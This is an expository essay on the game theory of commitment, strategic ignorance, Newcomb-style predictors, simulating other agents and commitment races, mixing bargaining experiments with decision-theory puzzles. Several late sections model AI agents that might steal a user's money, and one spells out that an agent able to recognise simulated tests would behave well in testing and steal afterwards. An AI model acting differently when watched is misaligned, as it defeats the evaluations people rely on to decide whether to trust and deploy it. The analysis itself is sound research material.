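A commitment may not help a player who can easily undo it, but if two players make commitments that neither can undo, both may lose. Vincent Crawford's 1982 bargaining model allows for both possibilities. Each bargainer can try to commit to a demand, and only afterwards learns, in private, how much they would lose by backing down. Crawford showed that when this loss is unlikely to be large, every equilibrium involves some risk of disagreement (as described in Dutta 2011, *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*).

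A simplified version shows why. Ann and Bob again have 10 units to divide, and each can stay flexible or try to commit to a demand for 8. An attempt succeeds with probability h, and if it fails, the player can back down for free. If one player is committed and the other isn't, they get 8 and 2. If neither is committed, they get 5 each, and if both are, they get nothing. Ann's average payoffs are:

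| | Bob stays flexible | Bob tries to commit |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann stays flexible** | 5 | 5 − 3h |
| **Ann tries to commit** | 5 + 3h | 5 − 5h² |

If h is below 0.6, Ann does better by trying to commit whatever Bob does, and the same is true for Bob. When h is 0.5, both try, and a quarter of the time both succeed and get nothing. Each averages 3.75, less than the 5 each would get if both stayed flexible.

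If h is 0.8 and Bob is trying to commit, Ann gets 2.6 by staying flexible and only 1.8 by trying to commit too. There are then equilibria in which only one player tries, and in these the players never disagree. Less reliable commitments can therefore cause more conflict, because each player risks trying to commit on the chance that the other's attempt will fail.

It is hard to commit by not thinking, because it is usually easy to start thinking again. Player 1 in the guessing game couldn't easily prove that he hadn't run a program, and proving that he wouldn't run it later would be even harder. Ann's refusal is more reliable if she destroys her only means of seeing Bob's demand, or if she has to submit her own demand before his arrives.

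### Pretending to be inflexible

A player can also pretend to be unable to respond. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, study bargainers who each have some chance of being completely inflexible. A flexible player can imitate an inflexible one, hoping the other will give in. Dutta (2023) lists Abreu and Gul's model and Rubinstein's model of alternating offers as the two main approaches to bargaining over time, with Schelling's as a third.

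The result resembles a war of attrition, as Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, points out. Suppose Ann and Bob both insist on 8 of the 10 units, and a day's delay reduces the value of any payoff by 10%. Ann can have 2 now by giving in. If she plans to give in tomorrow unless Bob gives in first, and he does so with probability p, she expects:

0.9 × [8p + 2(1 − p)]

This equals 2 when p is about 3.7%, so in a symmetric equilibrium each gives in at roughly this rate. Each expects a payoff of about 2, so neither has gained anything by pretending to be inflexible, and together they lose about 6 of the 10 units to delay.

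Abreu and Gul show that delay disappears as the chance that a player is truly inflexible approaches zero. If there are also many kinds of inflexible player to imitate, the players' payoffs are inversely proportional to their discount rates. With rates of 5% and 10%, the more patient player gets two-thirds of the total and the other gets one-third. An impatient player therefore can't get a large share just by acting stubborn.

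A rival has less reason to suspect pretence when a player's ignorance has an obvious cause. Wittbrodt (2025), in *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal*, considers a responder who doesn't know how close a deadline is, such as a prosecutor's office in which different lawyers handle a plea deal at different stages. Suppose the parties have 12 units to divide, and in each period the proposer can offer the responder either 3 or 6. A responder who knows the date will accept 3 in the last period, because the alternative is nothing. The proposer therefore offers 3 from the start, and the responder accepts immediately.

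A responder who doesn't know the date may rationally reject 3 in the hope of a later offer of 6, if delay costs little. In one equilibrium, the proposer offers 6 immediately because the responder would reject anything less. In another, the proposer offers 3 until the last period and then sometimes offers 6, while the responder accepts 3 with probability 2/3. With two periods and no cost of delay, the responder averages 3.2 in this equilibrium and the proposer averages 8, and they fail to agree one time in 15. The original equilibrium, in which the responder always accepts 3, also remains, so not knowing the date doesn't guarantee the responder a better outcome.

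### Do people refuse to see a rival's demand?

Poulsen and Roos tested the demand game with 254 students at the University of Copenhagen. Pairs divided 100 points over 15 rounds, with new random partners each round. In the main version, the second player chose whether to see the first player's demand, and the first player learned of this choice before making the demand. In two other versions, the first player didn't learn of this choice. The second player made it before the demand in one version and after the demand in the other.

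| When the second player chose | Did the first player know the choice? | Share who refused to look | Second player's average after looking | Second player's average after refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the demand | Yes | 70.7% | 31.2 | 46.3 |
| Before the demand | No | 18.2% | 33.7 | 21.4 |
| After the demand | No | 11.2% | 34.6 | 25.9 |

Second players who looked at the demand averaged about 15 points less than those who didn't when the first player knew about the looking, and about 9 to 12 points more when the first player didn't know. The people who chose to look may have differed from those who didn't, which might explain part of the gap. But in a fourth version, where second players always saw the demand, they averaged 34.6 points, also well below 46.3.

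The results fit the selection assumption well. When second players openly refused to look, about 90% of first players and 88% of second players asked for exactly 50. Fewer pairs ended up with nothing, so the average combined earnings of a pair were 92.4 points, compared with 77.1 when the second player looked.

Looking hurt second players less than the theory predicts. In theory, a second player who looked would get about 1 point. But first players asked for only 63 on average in such cases, and many second players were willing to get nothing rather than accept a very unequal split. In the version where second players always saw the demand, 70% of those facing a demand for 80 asked for more than the remaining 20. This willingness to punish gave them bargaining power even though they had looked.

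People took time to learn that refusing to look was worthwhile. In the main version, fewer than 40% of second players refused at first, but more than 85% did by the end. Players whose earlier refusals had paid well were more likely to refuse again. Most players in the other two versions chose to look from the beginning, so people evidently see the value of information more easily than the harm it can do.

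This learning may be slower in more complicated games. Poulsen and Roos compare their results with an experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann, in which subjects played two firms and chose when to set their output. Moving early was always better, yet many subjects continued to wait. Poulsen and Roos suggest that people see the danger of moving second more easily in a simple division of points than in a market, where they must also learn how output affects profit.

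### Do people refuse to learn what a rival will get?

Conrads and Irlenbusch studied ignorance of a rival's payoffs, with 592 participants in Cologne. A proposer chose between two offers, A and B, which the responder could accept or reject. Rejection gave both nothing. The responder's payoff depended on which of two equally likely cases applied, and the responder always knew which it was. The proposer's payoff comes first, in euros:

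| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Offer A** | 6, 1 | 6, 5 |
| **Offer B** | 4, 5 | 4, 1 |

If responders cared only about money, they would accept every offer, and the proposer's knowledge would make no difference. So any benefit of ignorance here must come from how responders judge the proposer. In the demand game, however, refusing to look can help even if both players care only about money.

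The most revealing result is how often responders accepted offer A in case 1, which gave the proposer 6 and the responder 1:

| What the responder knew about the proposer | Responders who accepted |
|---|---|
| The experimenters had told the proposer which case applied | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| The experimenters had kept the proposer ignorant | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| The proposer had chosen to find out | 14 of 35 (40%) |
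| The proposer had chosen not to find out | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| The proposer was ignorant, perhaps after trying to find out | 21 of 31 (68%) |
| Nothing about whether the proposer had found out | 8 of 16 (50%) |

Responders were most forgiving when the proposer had no way to know which case applied. Proposers whom the experimenters kept ignorant earned €5.69 on average, compared with €5.19 for those who were told.

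Chosen ignorance was less profitable. Responders accepted offer A somewhat more often when they could see that the proposer had deliberately avoided finding out than when the proposer had found out, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. The ignorant proposers also didn't earn significantly more, which the acceptance rates may explain. Responders always accepted B in case 1 and A in case 2, so a proposer who finds out can make those offers and earn an average of €5. A proposer who doesn't find out and always offers A gets €6 in case 2 but only about €3.50 on average in case 1, or €4.75 overall.

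Ignorance paid better when responders couldn't tell whether it was deliberate. In one version, proposers who tried to find out succeeded only half the time, so responders couldn't distinguish those who hadn't tried from those who had failed. Ignorant proposers in this version earned €5.20 on average, compared with €4.83 for proposers who had found out. The difference is statistically significant but small, and some of the ignorant proposers had tried to find out.

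About 24% of proposers chose not to learn which case applied when responders could find out whether they knew, but only 4 of 32 (12.5%) did so when responders could not. This suggests that many who chose ignorance wanted to influence responders, not just spare their own consciences. They also differed from other proposers in their intentions and beliefs. When the choice was visible, about half of those who chose ignorance said they would have offered A if they had known that case 1 applied, but only 3 of the 35 who found out that it applied offered A. Of those who chose ignorance, 82% expected responders to accept offer A from an ignorant proposer in case 1, compared with 36% of those who found out.

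Ignorance can also make a bargainer easier to exploit. Conrads and Irlenbusch cite a 1982 experiment by Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan in which negotiators made lower offers when they knew the other side didn't know how much money there was to divide. A low offer might then look like a fair share of a small sum, so the uninformed side had less reason to reject it.

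## Agents that face a predictor

A bargainer who refuses to look at a rival's demand gains only if the rival can observe the refusal. A predictor works out what an agent will do from the agent's program or way of reasoning, so it doesn't have to observe the agent's choice. An agent can then lose money just by being able to compute something.

### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard example, Newcomb's problem, in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent can take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone.

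*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) explains that Nozick gave two seemingly valid arguments. The first is that if the agent takes both boxes, the predictor has probably foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, so the agent should take only the opaque box. The second is that the contents are already fixed, and the two boxes together always contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, so the agent should take both.

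Evidential decision theorists accept the first argument. They rate an act by how good the outcome is likely to be, given that the agent performs it. If the predictor is right with probability p, the two choices are worth:

one box = 1,000,000p

both boxes = 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p)

Taking one box is better if p, the probability that the predictor is right, is above 0.5005. If the predictor is right 60% of the time, taking one box has an expected value of $600,000, compared with $401,000 for taking both.

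Causal decision theorists accept the second argument. They judge an act only by what it causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that they want a decision to produce a good outcome, not just evidence of one. If the agent thinks the million is there with probability q, taking one box is worth 1,000,000q and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, so taking both is better whatever q is.

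### An agent that can simulate its predictor

Suppose the predictor's program is simple enough for the agent to run. A post on the Alignment Forum, *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor*, describes this as a problem in which more computing power appears to hurt the agent. It quotes a statement of the problem by Gary Drescher and credits a formal version to Vladimir Slepnev. The problem is known as "agent simulates predictor", and it works like this:

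1. The agent runs the predictor's program and learns the forecast.
2. The agent treats the forecast as fixed. Taking both boxes then pays $1,000 more, whatever the forecast is.
3. The predictor can't run the agent's whole program, but it can work out that the agent will reason in this way. It therefore forecasts that the agent will take both boxes, and leaves the opaque box empty.
4. The agent computes that the box is empty, takes both and gets $1,000.

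An agent that can't run the simulation knows only that the forecast will probably match its choice. If it takes one box for that reason, it gets the $1 million. The ability to simulate the predictor therefore has a gross value of −$999,000, even though the simulation is free and accurate.

As with Ann's foresight in chicken, the loss depends on what the other side knows. The predictor would fill the box if it wrongly believed that the agent couldn't simulate it. The agent would then discover this, take both boxes and get $1,001,000.

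The simulation also does no harm to some agents:

| Type of agent | Payoff if it can't simulate the predictor | Payoff if it can |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box unless it knows the forecast | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Always takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Always takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The post also describes two formal versions, in which the agent and the predictor both search for mathematical proofs. One of them uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The other uses ZFC, a stronger system that can prove that Peano arithmetic is reliable. The agent looks for a proof that one of its choices leads to $1,001,000, then to $1,000,000, then to $1,000. It makes the first choice for which it finds such a proof. The predictor fills the box if it proves that the agent will take one box.

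In the version that goes well for the agent, it uses ZFC but can check only proofs up to a certain length, while the predictor uses Peano arithmetic with no limit on proof length. The agent can prove that its taking one box is equivalent to the predictor proving that it will. It can therefore prove that taking one box leads to $1,000,000. Because it can't prove that either choice leads to more, it takes one box and gets the million.

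In the other version, the agent and the predictor swap systems and limits. The agent now has enough time to reproduce the predictor's whole search and find out what is in the box. If the box is full, the agent can prove that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000. If it is empty, the agent can prove that taking both leads to $1,000. The agent takes both in either case, and the predictor proves this and leaves the box empty.

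The swap gives the agent more time but weaker axioms. A commenter on the post points out that the second agent can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, and that it might therefore be right to take both boxes. So the example doesn't show that extra computing power is enough to cause the loss. An agent that also had good reason to trust the predictor might avoid the loss.

Thinking can also make an agent too slow to predict. Suppose the predictor runs a copy of the agent for 1,000 steps, and assumes that the agent will take both boxes if the copy hasn't finished by then. An agent that decides to take one box after 10 steps gets the million, but an agent that checks its reasoning for 2,000 steps before making the same choice gets nothing.

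*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a two-player version, in which a human and an agent that can fully simulate the human play the demand game over 10 units. Simulating hurts the agent, just as looking hurt Ann, because the human can safely demand 9.

### A wager on a digit of π

Another problem separates computing from predicting the predictor. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, a predictor bases an offer on the 10,000th decimal digit of π, which the agent hasn't computed. If the digit is even, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If the digit is odd, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it expects the agent would have paid had the digit been even.

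Before computing the digit, the agent has no reason to think that it is odd rather than even. A policy of paying is then worth:

½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950

Suppose the agent computes the digit before deciding whether to pay. The digit is 8, so paying $100 can't bring the agent anything, and it refuses. It would have refused after any even digit, and the predictor knows this, so the agent would have received nothing if the digit had been odd. Ex ante, computing the digit has lowered the value of the wager from $4,950 to zero.

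*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives an argument for paying. Suppose an AI has to write a second program that will face this wager. The AI can't compute the digit, but the program can, and the AI will receive the program's winnings. The AI's only decision is whether the program should pay, which is the same as deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that is willing to bet on digits of π should accept, and so should write a program that pays. If the AI would itself refuse to pay after computing the digit, it would be building a successor that disagrees with it.

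A refuser can reply that the 10,000th digit of π could never have been odd, whereas a coin that landed heads could have landed tails. An agent that has computed the digit therefore knows that the $10,000 was never available. It is also unclear what the predictor is predicting if the agent checks the digit itself. When the digit is really odd, the agent will find that it is odd, so the predictor has to forecast what the agent would do after correctly computing that it is even, which is impossible. The wager is clearest when the agent takes the predictor's word for the digit, because there is then a definite answer to how its program would respond to being told "even".

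### Has the agent made a mistake?

Causal theorists say that an agent that simulates its predictor reasons correctly. Schwarz thinks it is rational to take both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem where both are transparent, because this guarantees $1,000 more, even though almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million. An agent that has computed the forecast is in the same position as one that can see into the boxes. On this view, the predictor rewards agents for being disposed to choose irrationally, and ending up poorer doesn't show that an agent has reasoned badly.

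A causal theorist can still want that disposition. Before the predictor makes its forecast, an agent that expects to take both boxes should be willing to pay up to $999,000 for a device that forces it to take only one, because the predictor will take account of this commitment.

Schwarz is replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. Updateless theorists apply a similar standard. They recommend an updateless policy, which the agent chooses by its ex ante value and follows even after learning facts that make a different act look better. Such an agent takes one box after computing the forecast and pays the $100 after computing the digit, without needing a device to force it.

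Updateless theorists think the computation is harmless, because an agent that keeps to its policy can run it and do equally well. They attribute the loss to reconsidering the policy afterwards. Causal theorists think reconsidering is correct and the predictor's response causes the loss. Both agree that an agent is worse off ex ante if it can compute the answer and will act on it.

Judging agents by their winnings has a weakness, because a predictor could reward any disposition, including one to take both boxes. An updateless theorist can answer that the payout in Newcomb's problem depends only on what the agent chooses, not on how it reaches the choice. This answer doesn't cover the predictor that stops after 1,000 steps, which treats two agents differently although both take one box. The updateless theorist also has to say how early an agent should fix its policy, since one that fixes it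 before learning anything may choose badly.

### Free information about the boxes

Evidential theorists can't rely on Good's theorem that free evidence never lowers a lone agent's expected utility. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms imagines that the experimenter in Newcomb's problem offers the agent a free look into the opaque box, and says the forecasts are equally accurate for people who look. An evidential theorist who looks will take both boxes whatever is inside, because the choice no longer provides evidence about the contents. Looking is therefore a sign that the box is empty. If the predictor is right 60% of the time, the agent expects $401,000 from looking and $600,000 from taking one box without looking, so it should refuse the look.

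Causal theorists have no such reason to refuse. They take both boxes whether or not they look, and looking can't change what is in the box, so looking has zero gross value. More generally, Skyrms shows that Good's theorem holds for causal decision theory under the theorem's usual conditions.

*Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory* (Maher, 1990) qualifies this result by showing that causal theorists may refuse free evidence if they can't control their own later choices. Suppose a predictor has put $100 in box A if it expects the agent to read a certain leaflet, and in box B otherwise. The leaflet is free and contains only a faint hint about where the money is. The agent is 90% sure that it won't read the leaflet, so it thinks the money is probably in B. If it did read the leaflet, it would conclude that the money was in A and choose A. But reading can't move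 the money, and the agent now thinks there is only about a 10% chance that the money is in A. It therefore expects to win about $10 if it reads the leaflet and $90 if it doesn't.

If the agent could decide now to choose B in either case, reading would do no harm. More generally, Maher proves that causal decision theorists who can control their future choices never have a reason to refuse free observations.

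The loss in this example exists only in the agent's estimate. If the predictor is accurate, agents that read the leaflet find the money in A and win the $100 as often as agents that don't read it. The evidential theorist's refusal to look into the opaque box avoids an actual loss, because evidential theorists who look end up poorer on average than those who don't.

Deliberation can also fail to end. Skyrms describes a demon who predicts which of two boxes an agent will choose and puts money in the other, $1,000 if it is A or $1,100 if it is B. An agent that leans towards B realizes that the demon has probably foreseen this and put the money in A, so it leans towards A instead. The same reasoning then sends it back to B. If the agent changes its mind gradually, it settles at a 48% inclination to choose A. Both boxes then look equally good, and it still hasn't chosen one. It can't toss a coin,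 because the demon will boil it in oil if she catches it randomising.

Good's theorem doesn't apply here, because the agent may never choose. Skyrms concludes that an agent at risk of getting stuck may do better by picking a box immediately. A time limit would also help, as long as the agent has an acceptable default for when time runs out.

### Predicting a tennis serve

In all of these problems, the predictor can compute its forecasts without any loss of utility. If the computation reduced its utility, an agent could protect itself by acting in ways that take a lot of computation to predict. Halpern and Pass show this with a simplified game of tennis.

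The server sends each serve left or right, and the receiver can guess the direction or decline to guess. If the guess is correct, the receiver gains 1 point and the server loses 1. A wrong guess does the reverse, and both get 0 if the receiver doesn't guess. If the server tosses more than a set number of coins, say 100 for 1,000 serves, it loses more than the whole match is worth. The receiver loses a small amount for using any program that makes guesses, and a huge amount if the program is too large or too slow.

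The server can use a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short random sequence into a longer one that looks random to anyone with limited computing power. No program within the receiver's limits can guess the next direction with probability above ½ + ε, so each guess gains the receiver at most 2ε points on average. If ε is 1/10,000, guessing all 1,000 serves gains at most 0.2 points on average.

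Halpern and Pass set the small penalty at ε times the number of serves, plus 1, which here is 1.1 points. The receiver therefore does better by not guessing, and since the server can't gain by changing programs either, this is an equilibrium. (The penalty is large enough only if ε times the number of serves is below 1. With a weaker generator it would have to be about twice as large.)

The receiver could beat this server if computation were free. After watching somewhat more than 100 serves, the receiver could search the 2^100 possible sequences of coin tosses, usually find the one that fits, and predict the rest of the match. The server is safe because the search takes far more computation than the receiver's possible winnings would justify.

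Halpern and Pass use the game to explain a 2001 study by Walker and Wooders, who found that professional players switch between left and right too often. The game fits this finding only loosely. Switching too often is a simple pattern, and a receiver who used it to guess right 55% of the time would gain about 100 points over 1,000 serves. The explanation therefore works only if watching for the pattern takes a lot of concentration.

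### Paying to simulate another player

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) let one player give up some payoff to learn exactly what the other will do. They note that the predictor in Newcomb's problem usually follows a fixed rule, whereas the simulating player has its own interests and may decide that a forecast isn't worth the lost payoff.

In their main example, Alice can let an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her savings of $100,000. Bobble decides in advance whether the AI will cooperate or steal the money. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first:

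| | AI cooperates | AI steals |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts it** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice trusts the AI, Bobble does better by having it steal. She therefore walks out, and both get nothing.

Now suppose that Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI before deciding. She can't do this every time in equilibrium, because Bobble would then always choose cooperation and she could save her money by trusting it blindly. Instead, she simulates five times in six and trusts blindly otherwise. Bobble expects 25 from cooperating and ⅙ × 150 = 25 from stealing, so it is willing to randomise. It chooses stealing 7% of the time, which makes Alice indifferent too:

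trusting blindly = 0.93 × 25 − 0.07 × 100 = 16.25

simulating = 0.93 × 25 − 7 = 16.25

Running the simulation has zero net value for Alice, because it saves her 100 with probability 0.07 and costs 7. But having the option to run it raises her payoff from 0 to 16.25 and Bobble's from 0 to 25, because Bobble responds to the option. The predictor also responded to the ability to simulate it, but that response did harm.

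| Price of simulating ($ thousands) | How often Alice simulates | Chance that the AI steals | Alice's average | Bobble's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/6 | 1% | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 5/6 | 7% | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 5/6 | 15% | 6.25 | 25 |

A lower price doesn't make Alice simulate more often. It makes Bobble more honest. (The equilibrium in which she walks out without simulating also remains at these prices.)

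Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose that if one player could commit to an action in advance, both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game. If the second player can simulate the first with a small enough loss of payoff, there is a new equilibrium that is better for both. The proof assumes that whenever two replies are equally good for the simulator, they are also equally good for the simulated player.

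Cheap simulation can also hurt both players. In another of their examples, two people can start a business that earns each of them 100. The second person protects their savings with a random four-letter password. If the first person guesses it, the first gets 200 and the second gets −10, but a wrong guess sends the first to jail, for a payoff of −999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so the first person won't try to guess. But if they could discover the password by simulating the second person for less than 100, stealing would be profitable. The second person would expect this and refuse to start the business, so neither would earn the 100.

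Simulation can even hurt only the player who uses it. In the next game, the row player can simulate the column player, and the row player's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player does better by choosing left, whatever the row player does, so the row player replies with down and gets 2. If the column player expects to be simulated, it expects left to lead to down, which gives it 1, and right to lead to up, which gives it 2. It therefore chooses right, and the row player gets only 1. If simulation is free, both outcomes are equilibria. If someone paid the row player to simulate, only the second would be. In zero-sum games, however, the ability to simulate never lowers the simulator's payoff, which agrees with the earlier results about information.

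When two players can predict each other, they may be able to cooperate without any payment. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 work on players who submit programs that can read each other. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy and defects otherwise. If both do this, each gets 3 under the payoffs used earlier. A player who submits any other program faces defection and gets at most −3.

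### When the simulator learns only the probabilities

Kovařík and colleagues' 2023 model assumes that a simulation reveals even the outcome of the other player's coin tosses. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, the simulating player learns only the probability of each action, and simulation no longer helps in the basic trust game.

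In their version, Bob submits a robot to manage Alice's $100,000. If she trusts it and it cooperates, each gains $20,000. If it steals, she loses $100,000 and he gains $100,000. Simulating the robot costs her $2,000. If Bob's robot always cooperated, he could replace it with one that cooperated 99% of the time, and Alice would still trust it after simulating it. He could keep lowering the rate to about 83.5%. Trusting would then be worth only $200 to Alice, which is still better than walking out once she has paid for the simulation. But she can foresee this before paying, and $200 doesn't cover the $2,000 cost, so she doesn't simulate. The only equilibrium is for her to walk out.

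Simulation helps again if Alice can trust the robot partially. Suppose partial trust gives each player 10 if the robot cooperates, and gives Alice −25 and Bob 25 if it steals. Alice prefers partial trust to full trust if the robot cooperates less than about 88.3% of the time, and Bob does worse under partial trust. So he mostly submits a robot that cooperates about 88.3% of the time, and occasionally one that always steals. Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes gives partial trust without simulating. In this equilibrium, Alice averages about 3.4 and Bob about 17.2.

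The weaker kind of simulation is better when cooperation depends on privacy. In the password example, it would reveal only that the second person picks a password at random, so the first person still couldn't steal the money and the two could safely start the business. Kovařík and colleagues also prove that deciding whether this kind of simulation creates a better equilibrium is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it quickly for every large game.

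### Agents that might be in the simulation

These models assume that the simulated agent can't tell a simulation from the real situation. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) points out that this matters in Newcomb's problem too. If the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts in detail, the agent can't be sure that it isn't the simulated copy. Simulating a person this way is far beyond current technology, but a predictor could easily copy the state of an AI running on a digital computer.

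This possibility gives even a causal theorist a reason to take one box. Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to be the copy or the original, and cares only about how much the original wins. If it is the copy, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in the box, so one-boxing has an expected gain of ½ × $1,000,000 = $500,000. Taking both boxes gains an extra $1,000 only if the agent is the original, for an expected gain of $500.

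*Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) applies the same idea to an AI agent that can invest a user's money, for a payoff of 1, or steal it, for a payoff of 3. The user first runs the agent once in a simulation. If it steals there, the user doesn't give it the money, and it gets nothing. An agent that can't tell which situation it is in must steal with the same probability p in both, and its expected payoff is:

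(1 − p) × [(1 − p) × 1 + p × 3] = (1 − p)(1 + 2p)

This is highest when p is 1/4, which gives the agent 9/8.

The user can also run more tests. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), a simulator may test an agent several times and deploy it only if it behaves well every time. An agent that steals a quarter of the time would have only about a 6% chance of passing ten tests. More tests also change the agent's best strategy. With two tests, an agent that steals with probability p has an expected payoff of (1 − p)²(1 + 2p), which is highest when p is zero, so it does best by never stealing.

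An agent that could recognize the simulation would invest during every test and steal afterwards, for a payoff of 3. But if the user knew that it could do this, the tests would be worthless and the user would have no reason to give it the money. The agent's payoff would then fall from 9/8 to 0.

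## How long to think before committing

An updateless agent has to settle on a policy at some point, and so does any agent that hopes to gain by committing first. Thinking longer usually improves the policy, but a rival may commit in the meantime, and an agent that learns of this may do best to yield.

### One more step of thought

Suppose Ann gets 4 if she commits before Bob and her policy is sound. If she commits first to an unsound policy, such as demanding more than Bob could ever accept, she gets 0. If Bob commits first, she yields and gets 1. Her present policy has a 0.6 chance of being sound. Another step of thought is free and would raise this to 0.9, but Bob may commit while she is thinking. If s is the probability that he doesn't, her choices are worth:

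committing now = 0.6 × 4 = 2.4

thinking first = s × 0.9 × 4 + (1 − s) × 1 = 1 + 2.6s

Thinking first is better only if s is above 1.4/2.6, or about 0.54.

| Chance that Bob is still uncommitted | Payoff from thinking first | Gross value of the extra step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 3.08 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | −0.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.78 | −0.62 |

The threshold for s rises as the policy improves. Another step of thinking that raised the chance of soundness from 0.9 to 0.95 would be worthwhile only if s were above 0.93. An agent whose policy has less than a one in four chance of being sound should always keep thinking, because committing to that policy is worth less than yielding.

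Now suppose that Bob is in the same position. If both commit now, or both think first, each is equally likely to be the one who commits first, and the other sees this in time to yield. Ann's payoff comes first:

| | Bob commits now | Bob thinks first |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann commits now** | 1.7, 1.7 | 2.4, 1 |
| **Ann thinks first** | 1, 2.4 | 2.3, 2.3 |

Each agent does better by committing now, whatever the other does, so both commit and get 1.7 when they could have had 2.3. This is a commitment race, in which each agent gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to.

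They do worse if they sometimes commit without noticing each other, because both then get 0. Committing now is still the better reply as long as this happens less than 41% of the time when both commit now. If it happens 30% of the time, each averages only 1.19.

### Logical time

A faster computer would help Ann in this example, because Bob would have less time to commit while she was thinking. But it wouldn't help if she used the extra thinking to work out what Bob was going to do. Suppose Bob will commit next year to going straight in a game of chicken, and Ann works this out today. She swerves, just as she would if he had already committed. But if he committed last year and she hasn't thought about him, she may commit to going straight too, and committing first gains him nothing.

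Logical time orders agents by who has reasoned about whom. Ann is later than Bob in logical time if her choice depends on her reasoning about his, regardless of who chooses first. *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (Demski, 2018) gives the example of a chess player who imagines moving a bishop, sees that the imagined game ends in defeat, and leaves the bishop where it is. The real game is logically later than the imagined game because it depends on how that game went. Agents that try to predict each other are competing to be later, although in chicken it can be better to be earlier. Demski offers logical time as an aid to intuition rather than a formal theory. For instance, two agents that each predict the other have no clear order.

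In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo argues that agents have a strong incentive to commit early in logical time, and may therefore do so before they have thought enough. His argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and will itself give in to credible threats unless it has enough of a reputation to protect. An agent that commits early can therefore control those that learn of the commitment later.

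Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each think briefly about this danger and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

Two standard definitions of a fair bargain are the Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose Ann and Bob have 10 units to divide, and Bob can use only 6 of them. The Nash solution gives each of them 5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Ann 6.25 and Bob 3.75, which is 62.5% of each one's maximum. If Ann insists on 6.25 and Bob on 5, their demands add up to 11.25, and each thinks the other is a bully. If they swapped standards, Ann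 would ask for 5 and Bob for 3.75, and there would be no conflict.

Kokotajlo argues that the race pushes agents to commit before they are clever enough to see the problem coming. He also thinks that AI systems could make drastic commitments more easily than people can, because they could change their own code. But he doesn't claim that disastrous commitments are the likely outcome, and he isn't certain that the problem is large.

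### Choosing a policy early and acting on it later

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, suggests choosing a policy after a little thought and using the results of further thought only to carry it out. The method uses a logical inductor, a procedure that assigns probabilities to unproved statements and improves them as it runs. It works like a market in which programs bet on the statements and the prices serve as probabilities. The agent takes four steps:

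1. It runs the inductor for a short time.
2. It uses the resulting probabilities to choose the policy with the highest expected utility. A policy here is a program that takes the inductor's later probabilities and returns an act.
3. It runs the inductor for much longer.
4. It gives the improved probabilities to the policy and performs the act that the policy returns.

For example, an agent with time for a million steps of computation might choose its policy after 20. If the predictor then offers the wager on a digit of π, the agent will already have chosen to pay, because at step 20 it couldn't tell whether the digit was odd or even. It still pays after computing that the digit is even.

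The method also works when the agent can simulate its predictor in Newcomb's problem, provided the predictor has time to reproduce the first two steps. The agent chooses a policy of taking one box, the predictor foresees this and fills the box, and the agent keeps to the policy after simulating the forecast. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% confident that the agent will take one box, the agent can raise its average payoff slightly, to $1,000,040, by taking both boxes 4% of the time.

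In another problem, called XOR blackmail, a reliable predictor knows whether a rare disaster has struck the agent's property. The predictor sends a letter demanding $1,000 if either the disaster has happened or the agent will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. Suppose the disaster has a 1% chance of happening. An agent that would pay receives the letter whenever there is no disaster, and so pays $990 on average. An agent that would refuse receives it only when there is a disaster, and pays nothing. Neither policy affects the chance of disaster, so an agent that chooses its policy before the letter arrives will choose to refuse.

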